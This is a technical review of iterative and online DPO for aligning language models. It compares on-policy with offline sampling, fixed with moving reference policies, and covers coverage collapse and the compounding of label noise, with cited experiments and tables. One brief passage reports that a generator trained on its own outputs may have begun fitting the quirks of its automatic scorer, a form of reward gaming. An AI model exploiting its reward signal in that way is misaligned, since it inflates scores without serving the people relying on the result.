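If a reward model supplies scores instead of votes, the labels contain no random noise. Kim and colleagues show that the statistical floor of the error then falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, but that the final error may be as large as the reward model's own.

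### A fixed sampler that needs two rounds

Kim and colleagues remove the initial overhead of C by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that they compute before training.

Kim and colleagues take this distribution from the theory of experimental design. A G-optimal design is a choice of measurements that minimizes the worst prediction error over all possible measurements. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that, with d features, some design keeps the worst normalized prediction variance at d. Preferences reveal only differences between answers to the same prompt, so Kim and colleagues first compute a design over the answers to each prompt and subtract its average feature vector from each answer's features. They then compute a second design on these centred features to decide how often to use each prompt. Together, the two designs keep the worst variance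 at or below d².

Two rounds are enough. In the first, the design half of the batch ensures that no answer's reward is badly wrong, so the resulting policy covers the target well. In the second, the half drawn from that policy gives precise estimates where the target policy puts its probability. When β is about 1/R, each round needs on the order of dR²/ε² pairs, with no exponential factor. This count isn't directly comparable with the totals above because ε here measures error weighted by the target's feature covariance.

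For a table of ten answers, the optimal design is uniform sampling. The method is hard to apply to language models because sampling their answers uniformly produces gibberish. Kim and colleagues' construction also requires solving a design problem over all possible answers to every prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid going through all the prompts. A more realistic lesson is that some well-chosen outside data can make on-policy training work when the starting model is weak.

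### Which assumptions separate the theorems

Kim and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a fixed reference, and the ball of radius R guarantees a finite optimum. Under these conditions, the sampler can't change DPO's optimum. Chen and colleagues drop these restrictions and give each round unlimited labels. Unlimited labels leave no estimation error for better coverage to reduce, so their analysis shows only the harm from the feedback.

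The two groups agree about moving references. If each exact round uses the previous policy as its reference, each round contributes a factor of exp(r/β), so after K rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(K·r/β). Kim and colleagues point this out and advise against moving the reference in on-policy DPO.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* contains a model in which convergence and collapse are the same event. Answers are numbers, the reward is minus the squared distance from a correct value, and the policy is a normal distribution with initial variance s². Each round uses the previous policy as its reference. After t exact rounds, both the distance of the policy's mean from the correct value and the policy's variance have shrunk by the factor

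β / (β + 2t·s²).

At β = 0.1 and s² = 1, this is 0.048 after one round and 0.005 after ten. The paper presents this decrease as a convergence guarantee, which it is if the goal is the single best answer. With a fixed reference and exact rounds, it would stay at 0.048, the correct value for the target policy.

Cyclic preferences alone don't make on-policy sampling unstable either. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyze an algorithm that allows any preferences, including cyclic ones. In each round, the algorithm compares one answer from the current policy with one from the fixed reference, fits a model of pairwise preferences to all the data so far, and moves to the regularized Nash policy of that model. The total shortfall over T rounds grows only like log T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

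Their method uses no exploration bonus. With a fixed reference, every candidate policy gives each answer at least e^(−1/β) times its reference probability, so the learner keeps sampling all of them. But this multiplies the bound by e^(1/β), which is again 22,026 at β = 0.1. In the three-answer cycle, this learner would estimate all three win rates and settle near the uniform policy. Chen and colleagues' policy keeps changing between rounds because each round responds only to opponents from the latest sampler.

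| Result | Preferences | Reference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | Fixed | Geometric convergence to the target, given large batches |
| Wu and colleagues | Any | Fixed | Average shortfall goes to zero |
| Chen and colleagues, cycles | Cyclic | Fixed, mixed or moving | Oscillation if β is too small or the reference moves fully |
| Chen and colleagues, collapse | Strongly transitive | Previous policy | All probability on the top answer |

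### When only the best answer counts

The advantage over offline learning also depends on what one wants to learn. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures only the reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest learned reward. The proofs assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that, under every reward function considered, the best answer's reward exceeds all others by at least a fixed gap.

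On this measure, the expected offline error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. The total loss over all online rounds stays bounded, and the same result holds for online DPO. A vote between two answers shows why this is much easier than learning the whole policy. If people prefer A 73% of the time, the chance that B has the majority after 100 votes is below 1 in 40,000, while the estimate of that 73% rate still has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points.

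The exponential gap between online and offline learning in Kim and colleagues' comparison is therefore specific to the task of matching the target's probabilities. Coverage still matters under Kang's measure, because the offline rate depends on how often the starting model writes the answers in question. But that measure wouldn't count entropy collapse onto the correct answer as an error.

### Pairing the best of several samples

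Developers often sample several answers and use the best one, instead of drawing both answers of a pair at random. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality* analyses this in the same model with numerical answers, using a sampler that pairs the best of K answers with one ordinary sample. The curvature of the loss matters because the optimum can be estimated more precisely from the data when the curvature is higher.

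If the policy's mean is three standard deviations from the correct value and K is large, the best answer lies near the correct value and the curvature is about five times that of ordinary on-policy pairs. When the policy's mean is already near the correct value, the best of many samples lies close to that mean, and the curvature drops to at most three quarters of the ordinary level. In this model, best-of-K sampling helps most early in training and can hurt later.

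The paper also tested improved sampling on an 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing the preferred answers in UltraFeedback with the best-scoring samples from the reference model gave a 52.7% win rate against DPO on the original data. A second round, which used samples from the newly trained model, won 52.1% of comparisons against the first round and 58.6% against DPO on the original data. These gains are small. The first round's gain comes only from better answers, while the second round's gains also reflect extra training.

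### Controlled comparisons on language models

Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a larger Pythia reward model to label pairs of summaries. On-policy DPO ran for five rounds, with new summaries each round. Offline DPO trained for five epochs on the first round's summaries. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO kept improving, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first epoch.

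Llama-3-8B-Instruct was then trained on UltraFeedback prompts with β = 0.05. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three epochs of offline DPO. Offline DPO scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, at 57.2% against 55.5%.

These results agree with the theory but don't test its main prediction. The theorem compares methods by total labels, but in the summarization experiment the on-policy run received new labels in every round and so used five times as many as the offline run. A matching control would give the offline run five batches of answers from the starting model. The advantage of new batches over repeated epochs on the same data might account for some of the gap.

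In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that writes the answers receives the latest parameters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics, where a program checks the final answer, and on ordinary user requests, where a reward model scores the answers. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval results below.

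| DPO training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| Offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| New parameters every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 steps | not reported | not reported | 58.5 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 |

In mathematics, answers from a model up to 100 steps old worked as well as fresh ones. This fits the coverage argument, which requires samples from an improving policy but not from the latest one. On user requests, 100 steps were about three passes over the 1,000 prompts, which may be why that setting was unstable.

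In the on-policy mathematics runs from the same experiments, the entropy of the next-token distribution dropped substantially while accuracy improved, and adding an entropy bonus didn't reliably prevent the drop. Lanchantin and colleagues couldn't tell whether offline DPO had the same effect, because they measured entropy on the sampled answers, which in that run all came from the starting model. So the benefit that Kim and colleagues predict and the concentration that Chen and colleagues warn about can both occur in a single run.

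The gains didn't transfer between tasks. Online DPO on user requests alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

### Models that learned more from other models' answers

Online training does clearly better in these experiments, but both groups used capable starting models for their main chat results. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models for two rounds each, in every order of on-policy and fixed data. The fixed answers came from UltraFeedback, which collects answers from many models. One preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after both rounds.

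| Model | Before DPO | Fixed, fixed | Fixed, on-policy | On-policy, fixed | On-policy, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | 8.1 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

On-policy data worked best for Llama in both rounds. Zephyr gained most from fixed data followed by on-policy data. For the other three models, fixed data worked better in every round, and each model scored lower after a first on-policy round than it had at the start. Some of these differences are too small to trust individually, but the contrast between Llama and Zephyr is large.

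Sun and colleagues propose having a preference model compare the current model's answers with the fixed ones, then training on whichever set wins more often. This test picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases. Before training, Llama's own answers won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%.

They also trained Zephyr on a third kind of data, answers generated by Llama, which were off-policy but better and less varied than the UltraFeedback answers. In the first round, Llama's answers raised the win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own (5.6) and far less than UltraFeedback (12.7). In a second round, after a first on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers and 3.0 for more UltraFeedback. Variety evidently mattered more in the first round and quality in the second, where the quality of the answers may explain much of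 the apparent benefit of on-policy data.

This is all consistent with the lower bound of Kim and colleagues, which concerns offline data from the starting model. They note that data from another model would have its own coverage constant. For a weak model, answers from stronger models can cover the target much better than its own answers do.

### Rounds that stop helping

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using each round's policy as the reference for the next. A reward model labelled the pairs, and Fu and Xue then swapped a random share of the labels. The table shows win rates against the SFT model.

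| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

The decline at 70% is expected because most labels are then reversed. At 10% and 30%, fewer than half of the labels are swapped at random, which weakens each preference but doesn't reverse it, so exact rounds would keep improving the model. At 10%, the score from the labelling reward model also fell in round three, from 0.621 to 0.589. Exploiting that model's errors should have raised this score, so accumulated estimation error or poor optimization is a more likely cause.

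Other declines may have different causes. *BideDPO* (2025), which trains an image generator on its own outputs, reports improvement through round three and a slight drop in round four, and suggests that the generator had begun to fit the quirks of its automatic scorer. Kim and colleagues predicted that the compounding described above would cause a decline. In their experiments, REBEL, a method that fits reward differences and penalizes distance from the previous policy, peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% in round five, but a 0.9-point drop is weak evidence for their prediction. A variant that subtracts the reward already learned in earlier rounds rose to 44.1%.

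The source of the labels matters too. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a weak language model to label a 3-billion-parameter model's answers during online training. This did much worse than online DPO with a dedicated reward model, because the stronger model's on-policy answers were unlike those the weak model was trained to judge.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

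Deciding between these explanations for a large model would require labels whose true distribution is known. These could be sampled using a frozen reward model r, with answer A preferred to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), so that the preferences are exactly Bradley–Terry. In a second condition, the labels could come from votes by three simulated groups whose different rankings produce cycles in the preferences. Each condition would run for at least ten rounds, once with a fixed reference and once with the previous policy as the reference. The offline control would receive the same total number of labels, on new answers from the starting model.

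In the Bradley–Terry condition, one can compare distances to the target policy without knowing its normalizing constant Z. The algebra that gave the target policy shows that, for any policy π,

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*),

where π_ref is the original reference. The left side can be estimated from the policy's own samples, and log Z is the same for every run. Differences on the left therefore reveal which policy is closer to the target and by how much.

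With Bradley–Terry labels and a fixed reference, under Kim and colleagues' account, the distance should fall geometrically to a floor, larger batches should lower that floor, and the offline control should fall behind at equal label counts. Entropy should settle at the target's level. If it keeps falling, or the distance rises after a few rounds, the cause can't be cycles or a moving reference, which leaves shared parameters and incomplete optimization as possible causes. With cyclic labels, under Chen and colleagues' account, later checkpoints should start losing to earlier ones in direct comparisons. A larger β should stop this if the reference is fixed, but not if each round uses the previous policy as its reference. More labels per round shouldn't stop it in either case.

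## Whether the reference policy should stay fixed or move

Developers who run DPO in rounds must choose a reference for each round. Some keep the starting model throughout. Others use the latest policy, so that the KL penalty limits only how far the model moves within one round. The target policy is proportional to the reference times exp(r/β), so it changes with the reference.

### Two variables at two speeds

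A moving reference gives training two coupled variables. Stochastic approximation has a standard theorem for this situation, provided that one variable moves much more slowly than the other. Let θ be the fast variable, w the slow one, and

θ_(n+1) = θ_n + a_n · [h(θ_n, w_n) + noise],

w_(n+1) = w_n + b_n · [g(θ_n, w_n) + noise].

Both step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and b_n/a_n tends to zero. On the fast scale, w is then almost frozen. On the slow scale, θ has always caught up. The theorem needs three more conditions:

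- For each frozen w, the equation dθ/dt = h(θ, w) carries every starting point to a single equilibrium, Θ(w), which varies smoothly with w.
- The slow equation, dw/dt = g(Θ(w), w), carries every starting point to a single equilibrium w*.
- The iterates remain bounded.

With probability one, w_n then converges to w* and θ_n to Θ(w*).

This result gives no speed. Dalal, Szörényi and colleagues (2017), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, prove a rate for the case in which h and g are linear. They use fast steps of n^(−f) and slow steps of n^(−s), with 0 < f < s < 1, and project the iterates back into a ball at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. With high probability, the error after n steps is at most a constant times the larger of

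n^(−f/2) · √(log n) and n^(−(s−f)).

The first term comes from noise and the second from the fast variable's lag behind its moving equilibrium. A larger f reduces the noise but increases the lag, and the best compromise is f = 2s/3. With s close to 1, the error then falls roughly like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many steps.

### A reference that follows the policy never settles

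In DPO, the policy is the natural fast variable and the reference the slow one. Take a table of answers with Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited labels and a fixed sampler that compares every pair. Let θ hold the policy's scores and w the reference's, and let the reference follow the policy:

w_(n+1) = w_n + b_n · (θ_n − w_n).

For a frozen reference, DPO has one optimum, Θ(w) = w + r/β, up to a constant shared by all answers. The first condition therefore holds. But the slow equation becomes

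dw/dt = Θ(w) − w = r/β.

The right side is constant, so the reference drifts in the direction r/β without limit and has no equilibrium unless all rewards are equal. If t is the sum of the slow steps so far, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp((1 + t)·r/β), where π_ref is the starting model. As t grows, all the probability moves to the answers with the highest reward, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' collapse theorem for whole rounds.

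This collapse is hard to notice from the training loss. The DPO gradient depends only on the difference θ − w, which converges to r/β. The loss and the implicit rewards therefore level off as they would in a healthy run, while the policy keeps losing variety.

Smaller slow steps delay the collapse but don't prevent it unless their sum is finite. With b_n = 1/n, slow time grows like log n, and the probability of an answer whose reward is Δ below the best falls like n^(−Δ/β). If the slow steps have a finite sum S, the reference stops moving and the policy ends at π_ref · exp((1 + S)·r/β), so the step-size schedule determines the final strength of the penalty. Sampling pairs from the policy also slows the drift, because comparisons with the losing answers become rare, but it doesn't stop it.

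The derivation above assumes a tabular policy and exact Bradley–Terry preferences. Neither the classical theorem nor Dalal and colleagues' linear bound covers DPO on a neural network. The linear bound doesn't cover the tabular case either, because DPO's gradient contains the logistic function, which is nonlinear. With a frozen reference, a network can have many optima, or no finite optimum if each pair has only one label.

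### Anchoring the reference to the starting model

The reference can settle if something pulls it back. In Chen and colleagues' geometric mixture, the reference for each round is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α), where π_t is the current policy. Write x_t for the multiple of r that the log-policy has gained over the starting model. An exact round of DPO gives

x_(t+1) = α·x_t + 1/β.

For α below 1, this converges to 1/(β(1 − α)), and the distance to the limit shrinks by a factor of α per round. The final policy is the same as the target policy for a fixed reference with penalty coefficient β(1 − α), which is 0.01 when β = 0.1 and α = 0.9.

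If people prefer one answer to another 52.5% of the time, the reward gap between them is 0.1. The odds of the preferred answer then rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, with a fixed reference at β = 0.1, and by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, with the mixture.

The same calculation works for other ways of moving the reference. For exact rounds at β = 0.1, the table gives the coefficient that a single run with a fixed reference would need to have the same optimum.

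| Reference in each round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average of all policies so far | 0.055 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Mixture with the starting model, α = 0.9 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| Previous policy | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Previous policy, with momentum of 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0 |

In the second row, the reference averages the log-probabilities of the starting model and every later policy. The multiple of r after t rounds is then (1/β)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t), which still grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

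To stop the reward from compounding over the rounds, Kim and colleagues propose two repairs. One is to keep the starting model as the reference. The other keeps the previous policy but subtracts c·log(π_t/π_ref) from the reward, where c is a calibration level that the developer sets. For exact rounds, the recursion becomes

x_(t+1) = (1 − c/β)·x_t + 1/β,

which is the geometric mixture with α = 1 − c/β. Its limit is 1/c, so the calibration level is the effective penalty.

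A developer can therefore approach the same policy in smaller steps, as with mirror descent. With β = 1 and α = 0.9, 44 exact rounds bring x_t within 1% of its limit, which is the target policy for a coefficient of 0.1.

### Faster convergence to the highest reward

The case for using the previous policy as the reference rests on a different goal, which is to maximize expected reward with no KL penalty. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, show that iterative DPO with this reference is a proximal point method, which repeatedly improves an objective minus a penalty for distance from the last iterate. Because the penalty's centre moves with each iterate, the penalty never stops the method from reaching the maximum expected reward.

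He and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the reward after T rounds falls short of the maximum by order β/T, up to logarithmic factors. Near-ties cause the slow 1/T rate. After T rounds, the odds of an answer with reward Δ below the best, relative to the best answer, have shrunk by a factor of e^(TΔ/β), so answers within about β/T of the best remain likely. If the best answer's reward exceeds all others by a fixed gap, the policy converges to that answer exponentially fast.

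Their accelerated method adds momentum. After each round, it continues a little further in the direction of the last change:

log π_next = log π_new + ν · (log π_new − log π_old) + constant.

Here π_new and π_old are the DPO solutions from the current and previous rounds. The bound becomes (1 − ν)β/T. This is a modest gain because it only changes the constant factor, while Nesterov's momentum typically improves the rate from 1/T to 1/T² for smooth convex problems.

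A smaller β would give the same gain. The bound also has a statistical term, which is proportional to 1/(β(1 − ν)) and grows with the number of rounds T. If coverage stays the same, both terms depend on β and ν only through the product β(1 − ν), so the theorem gives no reason to prefer momentum over a weaker penalty. It mainly shows that there is a best number of rounds, because the optimization error falls with T while the statistical error rises.

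He and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with PairRM ranking the model's own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 17.1%.

| Round | Iterative DPO | With momentum, ν = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 31.7% |

The advantage may come partly from the choice of ν. Extrapolating from the first-round policy raised its win rate from 25.4% to 28.2% at ν = 0.3, but lowered it slightly at 0.2 and by a full percentage point at 0.4. These uneven results look more like evaluation noise than a real optimum at 0.3. On MT-Bench, the average score over all eight task types fell from 7.64 to 7.43 after three rounds of DPO and to 7.53 with momentum. Momentum did improve the average over the five types that He and colleagues considered relevant to the training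 data.

### Policy gradients that stall with a fixed reference

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a stronger argument for moving the reference. They study REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which raises the log-probability of sampled answers in proportion to their reward. They measure the starting model's coverage by the average number of samples needed to get a best answer, which is 6 if the model writes one in every six samples on average.

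A good starting model doesn't guarantee short training. Huang and colleagues construct a single-prompt example in which the starting model's coverage number is at most 6, each answer has its own score, and the gradients are exact. Yet during training the number grows to order exp(1/√ε), where ε is the permitted shortfall from the highest reward. They call this growth coverage collapse, and the required number of steps is at least proportional to the number reached. With all constants set to 1, that number is e^10, or about 22,000, for an ε of 0.01, and e^20, or about 485 million, for an ε of 0.0025.

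The cause is that an answer's own probability multiplies its gradient. For a table of scores without a KL penalty, the gradient for answer i is

π(i) · [r(i) − average reward].

A fairly good answer that is already common can therefore gain probability faster than the best one. The table shows the changes from one small step, in units of the step size. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so a KL penalty would not alter these numbers.

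| Answer | Reward | Probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | +0.027 | −0.011 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.7 | +0.060 | +0.021 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | −0.087 | −0.125 |

The average reward rises, but the best answer becomes less likely. In this example the drop is small, and A soon recovers. In Huang and colleagues' construction, the best answer becomes so rare that its gradient nearly vanishes, and the reward plateaus for a long time.

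A KL penalty to the starting model could prevent coverage from collapsing only if it were strong, and a strong penalty keeps the reward below the maximum. The target policy's reward can fall short of that maximum by as much as β times the logarithm of the coverage number. With a coverage number of 6 and β = 0.1, the shortfall can be up to 0.18, so guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 would require a β of about 0.006. Huang and colleagues show that a penalty this weak takes effect only after coverage has collapsed.

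One remedy is to reset the reference to the latest policy each round and solve that round under a strong penalty. If each round is solved exactly, the best answers gain probability every time. The shortfall after t rounds is at most β · log(C)/t, where C is the starting model's coverage number.

The guarantee survives small errors. If the KL divergence of each round's result from its exact target is at most

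1 / (64 · C · T² · log(eT)),

the shortfall after T rounds is at most β · log(2C)/T. Every policy along the way also writes best answers at least half as often as the starting model did, on most prompts. With C = 6, β = 1 and 100 rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.025. But each round must come within about 5 × 10^(−8) of its exact target, and for up to a fifth of the prompts the theorem doesn't guarantee coverage. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps between resets, so the theorem supports the design more than it supports current practice.

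For log-linear policies, several algorithms with resets provably need a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. In a simulation with exact gradients on a modified version of the construction, resetting every 100 steps avoided the plateau.

### Whether online DPO inherits the problem

The lower bound concerns REINFORCE. Huang and colleagues extend the warning to online DPO with a fixed reference because the two methods have the same optimum. In the version they consider, the methods also follow the same optimization path, which a shared optimum alone wouldn't guarantee.

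That version uses a squared loss, the average of (β·m − [r(y) − r(y′)])², over pairs of answers y and y′ from the current policy. Online training treats the sampled pairs as given, so the gradient ignores the sampler's dependence on θ. Since the average of ∇log π under π is zero, the gradient of this loss simplifies to

4β · E[(β·log(π/π_ref) − r) · ∇log π].

This gradient is exactly −4β times the one REINFORCE follows with the same KL penalty. With matching step sizes, exact gradients and fresh pairs at every step, the two methods produce identical policies, so the lower bound applies to both. For the logistic loss with Bradley–Terry labels, the two methods match closely when reward gaps are small.

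The sampler matters as much as the reference. If the pairs come from the starting model instead, the factor π(i) in the gradient becomes π_ref(i), which never shrinks. The best answer may still lose probability for a while, but the gradient that restores it does not vanish. Mixing some pairs from the starting model into each batch should also prevent the exponential delay, at least for a tabular policy. Huang and colleagues leave out this option because standard training recipes don't use it.

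The result is also compatible with Kim and colleagues' geometric convergence, because coverage collapse affects training that changes its sampler after every small step, whereas they minimize the loss exactly in each round before drawing new pairs.

### One algorithm, two verdicts

The two sides have partly different goals, as their judgments of REBEL show. REBEL fits reward differences relative to the previous policy. Huang and colleagues prove that its on-policy version reaches nearly the highest reward in O(C/ε³) steps, up to logarithmic factors, when rewards are bounded. Kim and colleagues call the same iteration flawed because of the collapse. Both are right about what the algorithm does, but Huang and colleagues consider it successful based on expected reward, while Kim and colleagues measure the distance from the target policy.

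Suppose two answers start with equal probability and have a reward gap of 0.1. At β = 0.1, the target policy assigns the better answer a probability of 73%. After ten rounds, each solved exactly with the previous policy as its reference, that probability is more than 99.99%. This raises the expected reward by only 0.027, but the model almost stops giving the other answer, which people prefer 47.5% of the time.

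A moving reference makes more sense for tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, than for matters of taste. In checkable tasks, all correct solutions have the same reward, so exact rounds multiply their probabilities by the same factor. The wrong answers disappear, while the relative odds of the correct ones stay as they were in the starting model. Approximate training may still concentrate on a few correct solutions, but the objective doesn't favor this. In matters of taste, small differences in reward may reflect which annotators happened to vote.

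### Resets and fading gradients

Another argument for moving the reference is that with a fixed reference, the curvature of the DPO loss vanishes, leaving the loss surface flat. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this as the stated motive for trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), a method from Gorbatovski and colleagues that changes the reference during ordinary offline training. Fu and Xue describe its two forms. A soft update blends the current policy into the reference, and a hard update periodically replaces the reference with the current policy.

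The curvature for each pair is proportional to σ′(β·m), which shrinks as the margin grows. A hard update resets every margin to zero. This restores the curvature to its maximum and returns every pair's weight to one half, including pairs the model already ranks correctly.

On pairs with a single label, however, only the fading gradient slows the margin's growth. In the earlier example of one comparison at β = 0.1 with a fixed reference, the margin relative to the starting model is about 22 after time 1,000 and 46 after time 10,000. If the reference resets every 100 units of time, each interval adds about 4.4, so the margin grows linearly instead of logarithmically and reaches about 44 and 443 at those times. A soft update that blends the policy into the latest reference has the same problem, because nothing ties that reference to the starting model.

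Kang and colleagues saw this kind of failure in image generators. When they reset the reference every 32 training steps, the model lost its ability to produce plausible images. They then estimated how far the reference had moved from the pretrained model and froze it once the estimate passed a threshold, which stops the motion described by the slow equation.

The capped reference, combined with a change in how training weights the steps of image generation, raised DPO's win rate against the pretrained model from 69.4% to 78.8% on one test set, averaged across five automatic scorers. Two other preference methods gained only about one point or less. Because these results combine two changes, they don't isolate the effect of the reference.

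In *Online DPO* (2024), Qi, Li and colleagues describe *fast-slow DPO*, which keeps the reference fixed and trains two small add-on modules at different speeds. Each module minimizes the DPO loss, and an extra term rewards it for having a larger margin than the other. While the two margins are close, this term still produces a gradient on pairs that both modules already rank correctly, so it also counteracts the fading DPO gradient. Qi and colleagues report better results than DPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue tasks.

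Despite its name, the method of Qi and colleagues has no two-timescale convergence theorem. Its fast and slow modules exchange roles whenever the slow one has the lower loss. Qi and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on the regret, the excess loss over the best fixed parameters. Reducing that bound permits a smaller regret but doesn't guarantee one.

### Noise carried from round to round

Each round's reward estimate has errors, and a moving reference preserves them. Suppose that round k estimates r + e_k, with independent errors. With the previous policy as reference, the log-policy after K exact rounds has gained

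(K·r + e_1 + … + e_K) / β.

With a fixed reference and fresh data in each round, it has gained (r + e_K)/β, and earlier errors have disappeared.

Again, whether this counts against the moving reference depends on the goal. Suppose the true reward gap is 0.1 in favour of A, the error in each round's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, and β is 0.1. With a fixed reference, each round adds 1 ± 3 to the reference's log-odds for A, so the policy moves towards the wrong answer 37% of the time. After ten rounds with a moving reference, the total added is 10 ± 9.5, and the chance of having moved the wrong way is about 15%. The signal grows faster than the noise, but when the policy is wrong, it is often almost certain of the wrong answer.

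A learner with a fixed reference can do better by keeping all ten batches and training on them together. Its log-odds are then 1 ± 0.95. The chance of favouring the wrong answer is the same 15%, and the typical result is close to the target. Pooling the data therefore averages independent errors without the compounding. Errors that repeat in every round, such as a reward model's bias towards long answers, don't average out under either method, and a moving reference amplifies them in proportion to the number of rounds.

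In Fu and Xue's experiments with swapped labels, performance declined in the third round, which they attribute to noise passed on to the next objective through the previous policy. Instead of using that policy as the reference, their method, TPMM-DPO, takes a weighted average of the parameters of all policies so far, with weights learned from preference data. With 10% of the labels swapped, the third-round win rates against the SFT model were 59.7% with the previous policy as the reference, 63.7% with a simple average and 68.4% with learned weights.

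This ordering fits accumulated noise, but slower drift would also explain why averaging helps. In the table above, three rounds with an averaged reference have the same exact optimum as a fixed reference with β = 0.055, while three rounds with the previous policy as the reference correspond to β = 0.033. Learned weights raised the win rate from 63.9% to 70.8% even when the labels were clean, so removing noise can't be their only benefit. The comparison also lacks a three-round run with the starting model as a fixed reference, which would show whether moving the reference caused the decline.

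### Coupled variables that do settle

A moving reference doesn't always drift. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the preferred answer in each pair comes from an expert dataset and the rejected one from the latest policy, which also serves as the reference. Let p* be the expert distribution and p_k the policy after round k. An answer's fitted reward is then log(p*/p_k), because this makes each ordering of a pair as likely as it is in the data. An exact round gives

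log p_(k+1) = log p_k + (1/β) · log(p*/p_k) + constant.

The reward vanishes when the policy matches the expert, so a moving reference can settle there. But each round trained to its optimum multiplies the remaining error in the log-odds by 1 − 1/β. The error disappears in one round at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the factor is −9, so each round overshoots and the error grows unless training stops well short of the optimum.

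Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, treat self-play training as a game between a policy and a reward. They measure convergence by a duality gap that averages the policies and rewards over all rounds, so it does not directly describe the last iterate. They also propose a version with bounded rewards to make training more stable.

Constrained preference training couples the policy to a different slow variable, the multiplier on a constraint. It maximizes reward minus the KL penalty while keeping the expected value of a cost c, such as harmfulness, at or below zero. The usual method subtracts z·c from the reward and raises the multiplier z ≥ 0 while the policy's expected cost is too high. For a fixed z, the target policy is proportional to π_ref · exp((r − z·c)/β), and its expected cost falls as z rises, at a rate of Var(c)/β. In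 the tabular case, if some policy has a negative expected cost, the slow equation therefore has a stable equilibrium, unlike the equation for a reference that follows the policy. A small β makes the cost very sensitive to z, so the multiplier needs small steps. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, note that one earlier analysis assumed prior knowledge of the best multiplier. Their method first trains a policy for reward with ordinary DPO, then uses it, without a separate cost model, to train a second policy that balances reward against cost. They bound both the loss of reward and the violation of the constraint in terms of the errors in learning from preferences. A variant that collects new comparisons with an exploration bonus removes the dependence on how well the original data cover good answers.

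## Whether the KL penalty is strong enough

A reference policy restrains training only if moving away from it incurs a large penalty, and the KL penalty can be small even when the policy moves far. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the density ratio π/π_ref, so the penalty per unit of probability is only twice as large when an answer is a million times more likely than under the reference as when it is a thousand times more likely.

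### The price of favouring a rare answer

Suppose the reference gives an answer probability 0.0001 and the policy raises it to 0.1, scaling the other answers down in proportion. The answer's contribution to the KL divergence is 0.1 · log 1,000, or 0.69. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio instead:

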